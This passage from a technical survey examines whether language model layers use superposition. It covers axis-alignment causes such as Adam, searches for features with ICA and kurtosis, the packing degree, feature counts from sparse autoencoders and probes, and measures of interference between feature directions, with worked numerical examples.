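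This left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so its behavior depends on the choice of axes. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whose updates do not depend on the axes. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus call the result conclusive. It is strong evidence for this model, but they tested only one small transformer.

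Activation functions can also make axes special. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, built small image autoencoders whose activation functions favored directions other than the neuron axes. In one, a layer of 24 neurons applied a squashing function along 48 chosen directions. Bird then swept a narrow cone through the layer's activation space and counted the activation vectors inside it. The vectors did not cluster before training, but afterward they clustered around the chosen directions rather than the neuron axes.

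Bird used a training algorithm and starting weights that favor no direction. The layer under study also had no activation function before it, so the clustering had to come from the learned weights rather than directly from an activation function squashing the values. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) likewise isolates activation functions as one of several possible causes of alignment.

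An activation function can also be designed to favor no axes at all. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) defines functions that apply the same transformation in every direction. If nothing else in training favors particular axes, features in such a layer should not tend to line up with its coordinates. Most coordinates would then be polysemantic even if the layer had only a few features on orthogonal directions. Removing the special axes therefore affects how much polysemanticity a researcher sees, but doesn't show whether there is superposition.

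### How far the neurons are from the best axes

Comparing a model's axes with random ones doesn't show how much better another set of axes could be. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the residual stream's own axes with both random rotations and the best rotation they could learn, using 12 language models from six families. For each target, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, they found the coordinate most correlated with it on training examples and then measured the correlation on held-out examples.

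The models' original axes did slightly better than random ones. When the targets were units in other language models, the average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. For linguistic properties, the average advantage ranged from 0.018 to 0.054, depending on the task. In a separate set of models, the advantage was about 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end, so most of it developed during training.

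The learned rotation did substantially better than the original axes in all 12 models, and a single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as separate rotations for each. A rotated orthogonal code would be expected to produce these results, but they are only weak evidence for one. The 16 tasks involve just 23 target variables, and 23 directions can easily be close to orthogonal in models with at least 768 dimensions, even if thousands of other features overlap with them. Testing for superposition requires looking for axes that isolate all the features.

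### Searching for one feature per axis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classical method for this search. Mixtures of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are good candidates for unmixed features. Kurtosis is one way to measure non-Gaussianity, calculated here from the values of many inputs along one direction instead of the many coordinates of one input.

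Suppose a layer has two independent features on orthogonal directions. Each feature's value f is +1 with probability 0.025, −1 with probability 0.025, and 0 otherwise. The averages of f² and f⁴ are both 0.05, so the kurtosis along each feature's direction is 0.05 / 0.05² = 20.

If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, one of the new coordinates is (f₁ + f₂)/√2. The average of its square is still 0.05. The average of its fourth power is (0.05 + 0.05 + 6 × 0.05²)/4 = 0.02875, which gives a kurtosis of 11.5. For a turn by any angle θ,

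kurtosis = 3 + 17(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The kurtosis is greatest when θ is 0 or another multiple of 90 degrees. A search for the highest kurtosis therefore finds the original feature axes, but not their order or which end of each axis is positive.

Now suppose that five features with the same distribution lie 72 degrees apart in a plane. The kurtosis is 8.1 along every direction, so the search cannot use it to choose one. A better search could not help, because an axis that responds to only one feature must be at right angles to the other four, and no direction in the plane is at right angles to all four. Since 8.1 is well above the Gaussian value of 3, a direction can be strongly non-Gaussian without isolating a feature.

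Some versions of the search allow only true rotations. An orthogonal dictionary, for example, is a set of m mutually perpendicular directions chosen to make the coordinates of each activation vector as sparse as possible. One way to choose them is to minimize the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. If only the first of our two features is active, with a value of 1, this sum is 1 on the feature axes and about 1.41 on axes rotated 45 degrees from them.

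Before rotating the axes, ICA whitens the activations, stretching and squeezing the space until they have the same variance in every direction. Suppose the two features in the earlier example, whose directions are 60 degrees apart in a plane, are independent. No rotation can separate them, so an orthogonal dictionary fails. Whitening moves their directions to right angles, and ICA can then recover both features. ICA is therefore a better test for the strong case of superposition, while an orthogonal dictionary is a better test of whether the feature directions are orthogonal.

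### Independent component analysis on language models

The first comparisons on language models favored SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that SAE latents scored far higher on interpretability than the original axes, random directions, principal components or ICA components. An overcomplete set of directions should score higher if the layers contained superposition, but it would also score higher if the ICA search had failed.

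Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that earlier work underestimated ICA because standard implementations often fail on language model activations. They fitted ICA to one million activation vectors from each layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. It fully converged in only 2 of the 12 layers on the raw activations. Rescaling every vector to the same length raised this to 8, and accepting layers where 95% of components had converged raised it to 10. For layers that still failed, they searched for fewer components. The 2023 comparison used about four million residual stream activations, so a lack of data is unlikely to fully explain its poor ICA result.

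In three language models, activations were nearly Gaussian when projected onto random directions, less Gaussian along public SAE directions, and least Gaussian along ICA directions. The high kurtosis of the ICA directions mostly confirms that the search worked, since ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because the SAEs were not trained to maximize kurtosis.

Expert annotators gave usable labels to 142 of 150 randomly chosen ICA components and were highly confident about 127. One component responded to "after" in both "after I finished my homework" and "ran after the ball", so it seems to track the word form. The annotators also checked labels on new sentences, which guards against some of the problems with top-activating examples. The audit covered only ICA components, so it cannot show how much easier they were to describe than random directions.

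Liu and Han also compared ICA with SAEs on two practical tasks. ICA was competitive with public SAEs when a probe had to identify a text's topic or another concept from only a few components. In the second task, they removed components to disrupt one concept while sparing others. ICA did better when they removed only a few components, but SAEs matched or sometimes outperformed it when they removed many. The two methods found related but different directions, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.43 between an audited ICA component and the nearest SAE direction.

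These results make ICA a credible tool for exploring a model, but they are not evidence against superposition. ICA can find real features in a layer that has far more features than dimensions. Suppose a 100-dimensional layer has 1,000 independent features with random directions, each active on 0.1% of inputs. The kurtosis would be about 14 along a feature's direction and about 6 along a random direction. ICA could return 100 axes that lie close to features, and most might have clear labels, but the other 900 features would have no axis.

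### Comparing complete and overcomplete dictionaries

A more direct test compares the reconstruction error of a complete set of m directions with that of an SAE that has more than m. Both must use the same number of active components per input, because either can reach a low error by using many. For example, a full set of ICA components reconstructs every activation vector perfectly when all of them are used, however the layer encodes features. Alternatively, one can fix the error and compare how many components each method needs.

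In the five-feature plane, suppose only one feature is active at a time and each method may use one component to reconstruct each activation. A dictionary with five directions makes no error, while the best pair of orthogonal axes loses about 18% of the activation vectors' squared length on average. In a rotated orthogonal code with two features, the right pair of axes would make no error, so extra directions would not help.

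However, a lower error for the larger dictionary isn't enough to show superposition, because more directions fit almost any data better. If the activation vectors pointed evenly in all directions and there were no features, two orthogonal axes would again lose about 18%, while five evenly spaced directions would lose only about 3%. The comparison needs a control, such as random Gaussian vectors with the same variances and correlations as the real activations. Superposition becomes a better explanation if the larger dictionary's advantage is much greater on the real activations than on the control. Liu and Han compared probing, interventions and the directions themselves, but not reconstruction error at equal sparsity, so their results don't settle this.

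### Why a search can fail without superposition

The search may be too weak to find a complete basis that exists. If Liu and Han had stopped at 2 layers out of 12, their result would have looked like strong evidence against a complete basis, but the count later rose to 10 without any change to the layers. One safeguard is to generate artificial activations from a known orthogonal code, with the same width and number of samples as the real data, and check that the search recovers that code. Passing this test does not guarantee success on real activations, which are harder, but an algorithm that fails it cannot support any conclusion about them.

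The search can also fail when features are dependent, since ICA assumes they are independent. Suppose the two features on orthogonal directions in the earlier example are instead always active together, with their signs chosen independently. Each has a kurtosis of 20 on its own axis. After a 45-degree turn, the kurtosis is 40, because exactly one of the new coordinates is nonzero whenever the features are active. The search would therefore choose the wrong axes. One could argue that the new coordinates are the better features, since each is active half as often, and the activations alone cannot show which view is right.

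Kurtosis is also higher for rarer features. For features that take the values +1, −1 and 0 as above, it equals one divided by the probability of being active, so a feature active a third of the time has a kurtosis of exactly 3, the same as a Gaussian. If both features are like this, every rotation gives the same kurtosis. The table below compares these cases, which I have simplified to two dimensions.

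| Features in the plane | Kurtosis along a feature direction | Kurtosis 45 degrees away | Does the highest kurtosis identify the features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, independent, each active 5% of the time | 20 | 11.5 | Yes |
| Two, always active together 5% of the time | 20 | 40 | No, it picks the wrong axes |
| Two, independent, each active a third of the time | 3 | 3 | No, all directions tie |
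| Five, independent, each active 5% of the time | 8.1 | 8.1 | No, all directions tie |

Only the last row has more features than dimensions. Other measures of non-Gaussianity can help with the third case, but they still assume independence.

In real models, Liu and Han found that components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer preceding tokens to respond, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A search that keeps only the directions with the highest kurtosis could therefore find many features for individual words but miss those that depend on a whole passage.

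Extreme values can also distort the search. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a method that rotates a neuron's weights to maximize kurtosis over the model's vocabulary. It often converged on "glitch tokens", which appeared too rarely in training and have embeddings of extreme length, so the method needed a mask to exclude them. Without such a check, an artifact of the vocabulary could be mistaken for a feature.

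Finally, a feature may have no axis of its own. In the earlier example of a nonlinear encoding, cats and cars are different values along the same direction, and they stay on one line under every rotation. The search fails as it would under superposition, even though the layer may have more dimensions than features.

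## Counting features against dimensions

Counting features is a more direct test for superposition than searching for axes. An m-dimensional space has at most m orthogonal directions, so finding more than m features, each with its own direction, would rule out every orthogonal code, however it is rotated. It would also mean that incidental polysemanticity can't be the whole explanation.

The count must include only features that vary separately and that one decoder can recover together from the layer. Suppose a layer stores two features, f₁ and f₂, on orthogonal directions. A linear decoder can read both, but it can also read f₁ + f₂, f₁ − f₂ and any other weighted sum, so counting every readable property would give a total above two even though the features do not overlap.

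### The packing degree

Shi and colleagues express this as a number called the packing degree. To calculate it, one first chooses a distribution of inputs, a tolerance ε and a class of decoders, such as linear decoders or linear decoders followed by a ReLU. Then

packing degree = (number of features in the largest qualifying set) / m.

A set of features qualifies if it meets both conditions in the definition of superposition with a decoder from the chosen class. A packing degree above 1 is the strong case.

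An orthogonal code has a packing degree of 0, not 1, because none of its features overlap. If two features share one neuron in a layer of 100 and the other neurons are unused, the packing degree is at most 0.02.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, which shows why the class of decoders matters. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer has one dimension and stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂.

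A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This is exactly right when neither feature is active or only one is. When both are active, they cancel, and the decoder reports that both are absent. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error for each feature is p². Each feature's variance is p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p² / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − p / (1 − p).

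For the best linear decoder, R² is the squared correlation between the feature and h. If each feature has variance v, the covariance of f₁ with h is v, and the variance of h is 2v because the two features are independent. The squared correlation is therefore v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2. This result doesn't depend on the probability p, so making the features rarer doesn't raise R².

| Probability that each feature is active | R², best linear decoder | R², ReLU decoder |
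|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 |

With ε = 0.05, the ReLU decoder meets the tolerance when p is below about 4.8%. The same layer then has a packing degree of 2 for ReLU decoders and 0 for linear ones. A feature can therefore be present even when a linear probe scores low on it.

The activations in this example are −1, 0 and 1, which is also what a single feature with positive and negative values would produce. A researcher therefore can't determine from the activations alone whether the layer holds two features or one. They also have to check whether the inputs that give +1 and those that give −1 are opposite ends of one scale, such as praise and criticism, or are unrelated.

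A more powerful decoder can recover features that a ReLU decoder cannot. If the layer stored the second feature as −0.9 instead of −1, the activation would be 0.1 when both features are active, and a decoder that can tell 0.1 from 0 would recover both features perfectly at any p. A layer could even store ten on–off features in one dimension by giving them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, since the binary digits of the activation would show which features are on. The number of features stored this way is limited only by precision. Shi and colleagues give an upper bound of (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable states for m coordinates, where each coordinate lies between −R and R and the decoder can't distinguish values closer together than δ. For R = 1 and δ = 0.01, one dimension has 201 states, enough for seven on–off features. Counts obtained with an unrestricted decoder therefore reflect numerical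 precision more than what the next layer could easily read.

### How much room the theory allows

If features are uncorrelated and recovery is measured by R², a linear decoder cannot recover many more features than the layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that for d uncorrelated features with equal variance in a layer with m dimensions, any linear decoder leaves a total squared error of at least d − m times that variance, so the features' R² values add up to at most m. In the two-feature example, each R² is 1/2, and the total is exactly one. If every feature must have an R² of at least 0.95, a layer with 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,052 of them. If linear probes recovered 2,000 properties from that layer at the same standard, some of the properties would have to be correlated.

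This appears to conflict with a result that allows many more features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for a single linear decoder to read d features when at most k are active at once. They required an error below ε on every feature for every such input, with feature values between −1 and 1. A width of order k² log d is enough, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the width.

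Their construction gives each feature a random direction. If the layer is wide enough, every pair of directions has an inner product smaller than ε/k, so k active features together cause an error of less than ε. Following the constants in their proof, this needs a width of about

m = (4k²/ε²) ln d.

Suppose there are a million features, at most 10 are active at once, and ε is 0.5. About 22,100 dimensions are then enough, or roughly 45 features per dimension. Allowing 20 active features raises this to about 88,400 dimensions. Garg and colleagues also proved that choosing better directions cannot reduce the width much, because linear decoding always needs at least the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k) dimensions. Nonlinear methods that search for a sparse set of features consistent with the activation vector can work with a width of order k log(d/k), a classical result from compressed sensing.

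The two results about linear decoders are consistent because they measure error differently. Consider a feature that is 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is about 0.001. A decoder that is off by 0.1 on every input satisfies Garg and colleagues' criterion for any ε above 0.1. But its mean squared error is 0.01, ten times the variance, so its R² is −9. Thresholding the decoder's output at 0.5 would recover the feature exactly. A simple nonlinear step at the end is therefore enough to give a high packing degree to a set of features that fails the R² test.

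These guarantees also cover the worst possible input, and typical inputs are much easier. In an MLP hidden layer with 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2, the formula above guarantees room for only about seven features when 10 are active and ε is 0.5, which is too few to be useful. But if the directions are random and each active feature has the value 1, the typical interference is about √(k/m), or 0.06, so a threshold at 0.5 would almost never produce an error. With 300 active features, the typical interference is 0.31, and false alarms would be common. The limit therefore depends far more on how many features are active together than on how many there are in total. These calculations don't show whether a trained network uses the available room, which has to be measured.

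### Counting the latents of a sparse autoencoder

The simplest way to estimate the number of features is to count the latents in an SAE, leaving out "dead" latents that never activate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives figures for three SAEs trained on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. It defines a latent as dead if it did not activate on any of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the SAE | Dead | Live |
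|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The number of live latents rose more than elevenfold although the layer had not changed. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so outsiders can't divide these counts by the width. The more basic problem is that the count shows no sign of leveling off.

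Some of the growth probably reflects real features that the smaller SAEs missed. The larger two had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. The model could list every London borough when asked, yet even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. A concept's chance of having a latent depended closely on how often it occurred in text, and passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, an SAE would need around a billion live latents to have one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. The live count therefore mainly measures how rare a concept can be and still have a latent.

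Some of the growth comes from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides a feature that a smaller one had already found. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Those eleven could be separate features of the network, or one feature that the SAE split because it had spare latents. The lack of a latent for a borough also doesn't prove that the SAE has missed a feature. The paper notes that the model could represent a place with a combination of more general features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

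Merging latents that point in similar directions is not a safe way to correct for splitting. Garg and colleagues constructed codes in which all the features have nearly the same direction, and a linear decoder can still read each one by discarding the component they share. Merging by direction would reduce all of these features to one.

SAEs can also overcount because their latents' activations usually cannot be negative, so a feature with both positive and negative values needs two latents with opposite directions. A 1,000-dimensional layer with 1,000 such features on orthogonal directions would need 2,000 latents. Counting those latents would give twice as many features as dimensions, even though the layer has no superposition. Curved features, which a later section covers, can each take up many more than two latents.

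There may be a principled way to choose the size of an SAE's dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examines whether a dictionary is unique when both its size and the number of active entries can vary. It concludes, roughly, that under suitable conditions any dictionary with one entry fewer must use twice as many entries to describe some input. The five directions in a plane from the first section illustrate this. If only one feature is active at a time, five entries describe every activation vector with one entry each. If one of the five is removed, its vectors have to be described by combining the two neighboring entries. Any other four directions would also need two entries for some vectors.

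This suggests looking in a trained network for a dictionary size below which descriptions suddenly become longer. But the result concerns dictionaries that describe every activation vector perfectly, and SAEs leave errors. The doubling also might occur on only one input in a billion, which would have no visible effect on averages.

### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that gives less weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share pᵢ. The number of effective features is

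F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

H is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Dividing F by the width gives their measure of superposition, and a value above 1 is meant to indicate the strong case. For four latents, F is 4 if their shares are equal and about 2.6 if one has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. The example with unequal shares casts doubt on this, because four features that vary independently need four orthogonal directions to avoid interference, even if three are seldom active. F can also be too high. If all the values were equally common in the orthogonal layer with 1,000 positive and negative features, the 2,000 latents would have equal shares, so F would be 2,000 and the measure would be 2.

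To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each model's activations and compared F with a reference value calculated from the model's weights. The correlation was 0.94. This is good evidence that the measure ranks toy models correctly, but a measure that was always double the correct value would have the same correlation. The reference value was also an estimate of superposition, not a count of the features that a decoder could recover.

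Bereska and colleagues also tested whether the feature count, F, levels off as the SAE grows, using small networks with 64 hidden neurons trained on a parity task. SAE training includes a penalty that keeps the latents sparse. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F reached a plateau, although a penalty of 10 suppressed the latents altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept rising at every size tested, which they attribute to feature splitting. A plateau is encouraging, but in these tests it depended on the penalty the researchers chose.

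Some networks show no superposition by this measure. In transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, F settled at about 12 and 10 respectively. When the researchers compressed the models' activations into fewer dimensions, the ratio of F to the number of dimensions rose to about 1 and stopped there. Further compression reduced F and eventually ruined performance. The researchers suggest that these tasks use most of their features on every input, leaving too little sparsity for superposition. In another experiment, dropout reduced F by up to half, even though earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. If F is roughly right, dropout spreads fewer features over more neurons, so polysemanticity can rise while superposition falls.

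In the language model Pythia-70M, the counts far exceeded the width. About 21,000 latents were active in one MLP layer. The paper converts this to 5,600 effective features in its text, which is about 11 times the number of neurons, but to 10,000, or 20 times, in a figure caption. Bereska and colleagues advise against reading either number literally, as a sign of strong superposition. They recommend using the measure to compare networks analyzed with identical settings, because changing the dictionary size shifts all the counts.

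Weighting by activity also makes F less suited to this purpose, because rare features are the easiest to store in superposition but contribute least to F. In Pythia-70M, the estimate leveled off after 20,000 samples, too few to include most features that occur once in a million tokens.

### Checking the counts against known answers

Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations with a known number of features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated an average of 20 at a time. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per input.

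When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. For one of these, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

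Korznikov and colleagues set the number of latents in each of these SAEs in advance to match the true number of features. Counting latents would therefore have given the correct total of 3,200 even for an SAE that had found only 3 of the features.

The benchmark tests whether an SAE finds the right directions, which is not quite the same as measuring the packing degree. With 20 features of size about 1 active in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is √(20/100), or 0.45, so a simple decoder would make frequent mistakes even if it knew every direction. Sparse recovery of k active features out of d requires on the order of k ln(d/k) dimensions. For 20 active features out of 3,200, that is about 101 times an unknown constant, and only 100 dimensions are available. The activations certainly contain 32 directions per dimension, but it's less certain that any decoder could recover all 3,200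 values accurately.

The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues used to check interpretability scores can also serve as a control for counting features in real activations, where the true number is unknown. In the main experiment, the SAEs had 73,728 latents and were trained on a 2,304-dimensional layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. In fully trained SAEs, 0.1% of the latents were dead, compared with 0.5% when the latents' directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training, and 1% when the weights that determine what activates each latent were random. All three versions therefore kept alive nearly all of the 32 latents per dimension that the researchers had chosen to give them.

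The trained SAEs had still learned something, since they explained 85% of the variance, compared with 57% for the best version with random directions. Across several models, layers and types of SAE, they did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and on probing and fact-editing tests in about two thirds of them. The live count is a poor measure because it barely reflects this difference.

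A different control keeps the SAE intact and randomizes the network. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and others, who found in 2025 that SAEs produce features even from transformers with random weights. Those features need not be artifacts of the SAE, because random networks can hold more recoverable features than dimensions. Suppose each of GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens receives a random unit vector in 768 dimensions. The inner product between two of these vectors is typically about 0.04 in magnitude. A decoder that thresholds inner products at 0.5 would identify every token correctly, which gives a packing degree of about 65 before any training. A feature count above the width can therefore be correct for a random network, so the same result in a trained network isn't evidence that training produced superposition unless the count differs from that of an untrained copy.

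Retraining the SAE is one more check. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to initialization among the known limitations of SAEs, citing Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Such disagreement makes any single list of latents doubtful, but it does not indicate whether the list is too long or too short.

Suppose two SAEs each have 10,000 live latents and 5,000 of them match. If the unmatched latents are artifacts, the layer has about 5,000 features. But each SAE's latents might instead be a random sample from a larger pool of real features. In that case, the 50% overlap suggests that each SAE found about half the pool, which would contain about 20,000 features. The matched latents might not be real either, since both SAEs could make the same mistake, such as merging two features that often occur together.

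### Counting concepts with probes

Probes avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides in advance what to look for. If 5,000 probes succeed on a layer with 3,072 neurons, the layer may hold at least 5,000 features, depending on how the researcher tested the probes.

Researchers often test each probe on its own dataset, with examples chosen to isolate one concept. If two features share one dimension, the dataset for the first might contain no examples of the second. The activation would then equal f₁, and a linear probe would have an R² of 1. A dataset for the second feature would give the same result. Yet on ordinary inputs, where either feature can appear, no linear decoder can achieve an R² above 1/2 on each. Testing the probes separately removes the interference that makes it hard to store many features together. The probes need to work on the same inputs, with all features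 appearing as often as they normally do.

Correlated concepts also inflate the count. A probe for "mentions Christmas" can partly succeed by reading a feature for December, and probes for "is about Paris", "is about Lyon" and "is about France" are far from independent. Given the limit on linear decoders, if the number of linear probes with a high R² were well above the width, that would primarily be evidence that the concepts are correlated.

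Nonlinear layers also make new properties readable without any training. Suppose inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, and a neuron outputs ReLU(0.8x − 0.5y). The output is 0.8 when only x is on, 0.3 when both are on, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting it from 0.8x gives 0.5 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. A linear probe that reads x and this neuron can therefore detect "x and y" perfectly, although nobody designed the neuron to represent the combination. The same is true for any neuron whose weights on x and y have opposite signs, which includes about half of all neurons with random weights.

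A probe can read the combination of every pair of inputs from a random layer with enough neurons. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, so a researcher who probes for "French and formal", "French and about food" and so on could find thousands of probes that succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

This count cannot exceed the width if every reading must be exact. None of the 4,950 combinations is a weighted sum of the others, so reading them all exactly with linear probes requires at least 4,950 dimensions. With a more lenient score, such as accuracy, the count can exceed the width. If each input is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, a given pair is on together only 0.25% of the time, so a probe that always outputs "no" is 99.75% accurate. R² avoids this problem because it gives such a probe a score no better than zero. Running the same probes on a copy of the network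 with random weights would show how many of the remaining successes do not depend on training.

### What a convincing count would need

Counting named features gives a lower bound on the number of recoverable features if the researcher tests them properly, because features that nobody thought of, or that the decoder fails to read, only make the count too low. Counting live latents gives no bound in either direction, because splitting and pairs of opposite latents raise the count while rare features lower it. The entropy-based count gives no bound either, but it is useful for comparing similar networks.

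To show the strong case for an MLP hidden layer in GPT-2, such a count would have to exceed the layer's width of 3,072. An SAE could suggest candidate features, but the researcher would then have to define each one by a property of the input and test it on new text. A single decoder would have to recover all of the features with a high R² on the same ordinary inputs. The decoder should be simple enough that the next layer could perform a similar computation, such as a linear map followed by a ReLU. A linear map alone could hardly recover more features than the layer has dimensions unless the features were correlated. The researcher would also need to show that no feature was mostly predictable from the others.

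Many of the inputs should have several of the features active together. Otherwise a list of 50,000 tokens, only one of which can be present at a time, would pass easily, as it does with random vectors.

Two controls would make the result much more credible. The first repeats the count on an untrained copy of the network. The second runs the whole procedure on artificial activations made from exactly m orthogonal features, some with both positive and negative values, and confirms that the count never exceeds m. None of the experiments described above meets all of these conditions, and even a count that did would not rule out a compositional code.

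## Measuring interference between features

When two features with overlapping directions are active together, each disturbs the readout of the other. The size of the disturbance depends on the angle between their directions, so superposition predicts which combinations of features should cause errors and how large the errors should be. Unlike counting features, testing this prediction does not require a complete list of the layer's features. The test's main weakness is that directions can also overlap because the features are related in the data, even when the layer has enough dimensions to represent them without overlap.

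### Signal, cross-talk and residual

Suppose a linear decoder reads feature i by taking the inner product of the activation vector h with a readout direction vᵢ. Shi and colleagues split the result into three terms:

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + vᵢ·ξ

The first term is the signal. The second, summed over every feature j other than i, is the cross-talk, or the interference defined earlier. The third is the residual, where ξ is the part of h that the listed features do not account for. If a feature is missing from the researcher's list, its interference ends up in the residual and looks like noise.

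The overlaps between features are the inner products of their directions. They form the Gram matrix, which has wᵢ·wⱼ in row i and column j. The overlaps equal the cross-talk coefficients only if the decoder reads each feature along that feature's own direction, so that vᵢ = wᵢ.

For the earlier pair of features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, a readout direction at right angles to w₂ and about 15% longer than w₁ removes the cross-talk and returns exactly f₁. When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of readout directions can remove the cross-talk for every feature.

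### How much overlap is unavoidable

If every feature direction has length one, the total squared overlap, counting each pair of features in both orders, is at least

d(d − m)/m.

This follows from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, the factors by which it stretches space along certain directions. They add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is d, and at most m of them are nonzero. Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. That sum is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at d/m each, which gives m(d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting the squares of the d diagonal entries, each of which is 1, leaves d²/m − d, or d(d − m)/m, for the off-diagonal entries.

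The smallest possible average squared overlap between d directions in m dimensions is (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which is zero when d = m and grows quickly as d increases beyond m. Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which is close to the minimum when d is much larger than m. For 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the minimum is 0.00128 and the average for random directions is 0.00130. A low average overlap is therefore poor evidence that training arranged the directions carefully.

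A related quantity shows how the overlap is shared among features. The dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of wᵢ and the sum now includes j = i. It is 1 for a feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others and smaller for a feature that shares its dimensions. Over all features, it adds up to at most m.

In the regular pentagon, the five-direction code from the first section, each direction has an overlap of 0.309 with each of its two neighbors and −0.809 with each of the other two. The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, so each feature has a total squared overlap of 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5. The total for all five features is 7.5, which is the minimum, 5 × (5 − 2)/2. Each feature's dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 2/5, and the five dimensionalities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane.

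The first four arrangements below all appeared in the toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained. The last is the 60-degree pair.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps | Total squared overlap | Minimum | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.333 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 3/4 |
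| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309 and −0.809 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2/5 |
| Two directions 60 degrees apart | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4/5 |

The last row shows that a dimensionality below 1 does not imply a shortage of dimensions. The measure can also be too high if some features are missing. A researcher who had found only two neighboring directions of the pentagon would calculate a dimensionality of 0.91 for each and might conclude that they hardly share dimensions.

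### Errors that depend on which features are active

To show that interference occurs, a researcher needs evidence beyond the features' geometry, specifically readout errors that appear when particular features are active and that grow with the overlap of their directions.

A test could first estimate each feature's direction from inputs where only that feature varies. On new inputs where feature i is absent and feature j is present, any nonzero readout of feature i is an error, which can be compared with the predicted value, fⱼ (the strength of feature j) times the overlap between the two directions. Doubling fⱼ should double the error, and the errors from several active features should add up. In an orthogonal code, the errors should be close to zero however the code is rotated. Errors from random noise would not depend on which other features were active.

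This test is partly circular. If activations are sums of feature directions, the errors of a linear readout follow from the overlaps between those directions. Finding these errors confirms that the code is linear and that the directions overlap, but the overlap may not affect the network's output. Later layers can filter out small amounts of cross-talk with a ReLU and a negative bias, as in the first pentagon example. Errors in the network's own output are therefore more informative than errors in the researcher's decoder.

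### Compound words in Pythia

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for superposition in the MLP layers of seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to a few neurons, to predict over 100 features in ten categories. One category was the presence of particular compound words, such as "social security".

In the early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated phrases, but a small combination of neurons identified a compound word much more specifically. If, for example, each neuron fired for a random 1% of phrases, one neuron would give many false alarms, but three would all fire for only about one unrelated phrase in a million.

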